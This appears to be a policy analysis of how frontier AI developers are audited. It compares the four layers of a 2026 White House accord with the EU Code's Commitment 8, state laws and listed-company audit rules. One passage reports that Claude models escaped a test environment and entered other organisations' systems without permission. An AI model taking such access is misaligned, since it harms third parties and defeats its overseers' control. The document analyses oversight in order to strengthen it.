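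External assurance is still useful if the reviewers can gather some of their own evidence and speak to the audit committee without management or the internal auditors present. The committee could then ask both the external reviewers and the internal auditor the same question, such as which safeguard they trust least. If the external reviewers name three and the internal auditor can't name any, there may be a problem with the internal audit as well as with the safeguards.

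## What laws, codes and pledges ask of AI developers

An internal auditor can resist management more easily if someone outside the company has insisted on the audit. Frontier developers have made most of their promises about internal audit in their own safety frameworks, which they can rewrite. External commitments and requirements include a White House pledge, an EU code backed by binding law, American state laws, and the rules for public companies.

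### The White House accord, clause by clause

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The document is two pages long, including a page for signatures. Microsoft did not sign, although it had the highest internal audit score in SaferAI's assessment.

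The signatories accept that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. They also commit to "four layers of controls and audits", which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces almost word for word.

In the first layer, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It must also ensure that its models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This promise followed disclosures of testing incidents by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic had described four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

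Those incidents happened during evaluation, which is arguably neither training nor deployment, so the promise to monitor might not cover them. The promise to prevent hacking isn't limited to those two stages. But nothing in the first layer commits a company to stop training or withhold a model, however bad the results are.

The second layer is an internal team that the company must "empower" to ensure that everything in the first layer is "operating as intended" and that problems get fixed. The signatories don't specify who empowers the team or whether it works for the chief executive.

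In the third layer, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the same controls are operating as intended. An accounting firm could do this by checking whether staff follow procedures, or a testing organisation could do it by attacking a classifier, and a board would learn very different things from each.

The phrase "operating as intended" does not cover whether a control is well designed. If a company intends to screen one conversation in a hundred and its software reliably does so, both the internal team and the outside auditor could report that the control is operating as intended, even though 99% of conversations go unscreened.

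The fourth layer is an independent board committee. It receives reports from the people operating the controls and from "the internal and external auditors and evaluators", and it must ensure problems are fixed. This is probably the most valuable promise in the accord, because it lets reviewers report to the directors.

This layer is also the only one of the four that mentions internal auditors. The signatories may think of the second-layer team as internal audit, or they may have listed everyone who might write a report. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They accepted that turning the four steps into law may make sense, and said they would carry them out regardless.

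### Four layers and three lines

The four layers don't match the three lines one for one. The people running the controls are mostly in the first line. The board committee corresponds to the governing body that the lines serve, and the external auditor is outside all three lines, as in the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 diagram.

The internal team could be in the second or third line. If it reports to the board committee and has no part in running the controls, it is an internal audit function, which is the third line. If it belongs to the chief risk officer's department, it is in the second line, and the company may have no third line. Both arrangements fit the accord, but the second is easier for most developers because they could rename their existing safety staff.

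The accord also doesn't give anyone the second line's power to refuse. In the earlier banking example, the credit-risk unit could refuse a loan before the bank paid out any money. The signatories promised to check whether their controls work and to fix those that don't, but they assigned no one to challenge a release beforehand.

### A team that both checks and repairs

In the earlier example of a misuse monitor, an update to a phone app let 15% of conversations bypass the screening software. An internal auditor would report this to the board, the engineers would repair it, and the auditor would later check whether the repair worked.

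Under the accord, the internal team must ensure that the repair happens. If the engineers are busy with a launch, the team might write the patch itself, or choose the quickest of several fixes and approve it. At the next review, it would be judging its own work. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' Standards, the team's objectivity would be presumed impaired for at least 12 months.

The team's incentives would change as well. An auditor who finds an unrepaired fault has done her job, but a team responsible for repairs must report its own failure to the directors. The team therefore has a reason to call a half-finished repair complete, or to rate the fault as minor in the first place.

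"Ensure" can have a milder meaning, that the team only confirms that the responsible manager made the repair and reports to the committee if not, as internal auditors routinely do. A company could write this meaning into the team's charter, along with a rule that every repair has a named owner and a deadline. However, a company that had its checkers do the repairs would comply with the accord equally well.

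The board committee has to ensure repairs too. This makes more sense, since directors can give orders to the chief executive and replace him if he ignores them. But the accord doesn't require anyone to name the manager who must do the work. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained of the same problem in banks, where shared responsibility had weakened accountability.

### What the signatories did not promise

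The signatories promised an independent auditor without defining independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. She notes that they also did not specify who is qualified to do the assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and would gain from stricter requirements, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the accord.

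One of her examples is a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then issues a favourable report on them. Another is a narrow assessment that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, and independent checks on the quality of their work, at a price smaller developers can afford.

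These proposals are sensible, but they would leave companies to write the rules for their own examiners. They also do less to protect evaluators from dismissal. Desai wants evaluators to be free to report bad news, but even a fully qualified firm may hold back because it wants its contract renewed.

She sees progress in a joint service from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents. The service combines an established type of report on a company's controls with technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter. Quarterly testing is much better than annual testing, but at the pace of Anthropic's releases in 2026, some models would still be released and replaced between tests.

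According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. A common auditor might have prevented companies from shopping around for a lenient one. There may be a good reason not to specify a method, since nobody yet knows which is best and a bad choice would bind all six companies. But the signatories could have decided who hires the auditor without deciding how the auditor tests a model.

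They didn't promise the auditor access to any particular records, a budget, or protection from dismissal, and they didn't say how often the assessments should take place. The Tribune reports that the four layers are supposed to give the public confidence in the technology, yet only directors must receive the reports, so outsiders may know that an audit took place but not what it found.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes American policy as sticking to self-regulation. A signatory that ignores the accord risks bad publicity. It could also face legal trouble if it lied to customers or investors about its audits, but it could avoid that by saying very little about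 them.

### The first deadlines

On December 3, 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. SpaceX attended in place of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

- By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
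- By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They will also "aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

These dates improve on the September text, which had none, but their order is odd. The external auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first there may be no agreed standards to audit against. If the company asks the auditor to help write them, the auditor will later assess controls it helped to shape, which is close to Desai's example of a conflict.

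The company may also hire the auditor before the committee first meets. At a company with no suitable committee in December, management would probably choose the auditor, and the directors would inherit one who owed the job to the executives. OpenAI can avoid this because its board already has a Safety and Security Committee. Other companies could sign a short contract in December and let the committee confirm or replace the auditor in January.

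Four weeks is very little time to recruit an internal team. Most of the companies will probably meet the deadline by reassigning existing staff, some of whom will have built the controls they are asked to check. That may be acceptable for a few months if the companies don't let them review their own work and hire others in the meantime.

The White House also described the auditor's job differently in December. In September the auditor was to assess whether controls worked, but in December the companies agreed to hire one "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model is itself a control, so if the outside firm does it, somebody else will have to check the firm.

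The Super Intelligence Force, which follows up the accord, also has the task of coordinating the federal government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, an article on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, connects the December meeting with this unit, which Trump announced in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Officials tasked with keeping America ahead may not press very hard for an audit that would delay an American model.

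### Commitment 8 of the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes much closer to the three lines model. Independent experts drafted it to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, and companies choose whether to sign. Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter covers who is responsible for systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

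Signatories allocate four responsibilities. Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. Ownership means managing the risk, including responding to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking how they manage the risk. Assurance means telling the board, or another suitable independent body, whether this work is adequate.

| Three lines model | White House accord | EU Code, Commitment 8 |
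|---|---|---|
| Board | Independent committee of directors | Oversight |
| First line | People who operate the controls | Ownership |
| Second line | Internal team, if it is part of management | Support and monitoring |
| Third line | Internal team, if it is independent of management | Internal assurance |
| Outside reviewers | External auditor or evaluator | External assurance, as appropriate |

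The Code describes one way to divide responsibility for systemic risk that the EU will presume is adequate. A board committee oversees the risk, and the executives who run activities such as research and product development are responsible for managing it. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring and may not also run those activities. The Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 principles would let one person do both.

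The Code gives a chief audit executive, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent", as an example of who might be responsible for assurance. The executive has to consider whether the company's processes are adequate. This is also a better question than the one in the accord, because she could criticise a monitor that reliably screened only one conversation in a hundred.

Signatories may allocate the responsibilities differently if this suits their structure, and the Code lists internal assurance providers among the possible holders only "if available". This is a weakness, because a company with no internal audit function has not necessarily broken Commitment 8. It would have to explain why another arrangement was suitable, which determined lawyers could probably do.

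Commitment 8 also requires management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, access to information and computing power to the people with these responsibilities. Including computing power is a good idea because an auditor can't run thousands of tests on a model without it. But the commitment sets no minimum for these resources, and it does not settle who may appoint or remove the person who provides assurance.

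The AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It does not require them to have an internal audit function. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with these duties, while other companies must show this in another way.

A developer that breaks the Act's duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There is no separate fine for a badly designed audit function, but a developer that ignored Commitment 8 would find it harder to convince the European Commission that it managed its risks properly. This gives the commitment some force that the White House accord lacks.

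In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Four of the accord's six signatories had therefore made more detailed promises about internal responsibilities a year earlier. For these four, the accord mainly adds an external auditor, which the Code requires only where appropriate, while the change for Meta is larger.

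### State laws and outside audits

American states have mostly relied on disclosure. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, large developers must publish how they manage the most serious risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. Outsiders can then find gaps in a company's plans, much as SaferAI did when it scored safety frameworks, but a published plan is weak evidence of what staff do.

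Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. The audits are external, so a developer could comply without employing any internal auditors. After the outside auditor delivered its report, nobody would necessarily check in the following months that the fixes had lasted.

The Illinois duty might indirectly lead developers to set up internal audit. An outside auditor needs organised records and people who can explain them, and can do less testing if a competent internal team has already tested the same controls. A developer that is audited every year may decide that such a team saves more than it costs.

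In California, SB 813 began as a plan for private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 as a plan for AI auditors to enrol with the state so that the public could report misconduct. Both plans address Desai's question about who is fit to assess an AI developer. They don't make a company's own auditors more independent, because a qualified auditor can still work for the head of research.

### What listing adds

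An AI developer that sells shares to the public must also follow a much older set of audit rules. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made stock exchanges require listed companies to have an independent audit committee. The committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside firm that audits the accounts, and resolves disagreements between that firm and management. The company must provide the funding that the committee considers appropriate.

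The Act also bars the firm from designing the client's financial information systems or running its internal audit, with narrow exceptions. Executives may not coerce or mislead the auditors. These rules settle most of what the White House accord leaves open, but only for a company's accounts. An accounting firm can give a clean opinion on a developer's revenue without learning that the developer's test for biological weapons is useless.

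The accord's signatories could easily have adopted the same terms for their AI auditors. Google, Meta and Nvidia already follow them in their annual financial audits. A developer whose audit committee chooses the firm that checks its revenue would find it hard to explain why its chief executive should choose the firm that checks its safeguards.

Anthropic will face this comparison soon. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. Companies file this document before offering shares to the public. Anthropic plans to list on Nasdaq under the ticker ANT, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO*, and could not sell shares until the registration took effect.

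Anthropic's co-founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust will hold most of the power over its board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, through a company in which each continuing founder has one vote. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, so Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from some of them.

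The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominations and governance committee. She would normally be ineligible because she is an executive. The exemption does not cover the audit committee, so the directors who choose the financial auditor must still be independent.

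Anthropic has also set up a safety and risk committee on its board, which seems the natural place to send the reports that the accord requires. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive, which is a good start. But a committee of two has no majority when its members disagree, and Narasimhan also has a very large company to run.

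A chief auditor who reported to that committee would have better protection than one at a company where the founders choose every director. If the committee refused the founders' request to dismiss her, they could not simply use their 50.1% to replace directors the trust had elected.

The protection may be weaker than it appears. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The auditor's protection might then depend on whether employees sided with her, and many of them will own shares that could lose value if she delayed a model.

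Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety, though Financial Express reports that the trustees are supposed to bring expertise in AI safety, among other subjects. If he is right about the trust in practice, the trustees could protect an auditor from unfair dismissal but might struggle to judge whether her findings were serious.

The table compares the accord and Commitment 8 with the rules on auditing a listed company's accounts. "Silent" means the text doesn't answer the question.

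| | White House accord | EU Code, Commitment 8 | Audits of listed companies' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | Internal team, and an external auditor or evaluator | Someone such as a chief audit executive, with outside help as appropriate | Outside accounting firm |
| Who receives the report? | Independent board committee | Board or another independent body | Audit committee |
| What access is guaranteed? | Silent | Access to information, with no list of records | Executives may not coerce or mislead auditors |
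| Who sets the budget? | Silent | Management bodies oversee resources, with no minimum | Audit committee |
| Who can remove the checker? | Silent | Silent | Audit committee |
| What happens on breach? | Silent | No separate fine, but fines for breaching the AI Act | Penalties, and possible loss of the listing |
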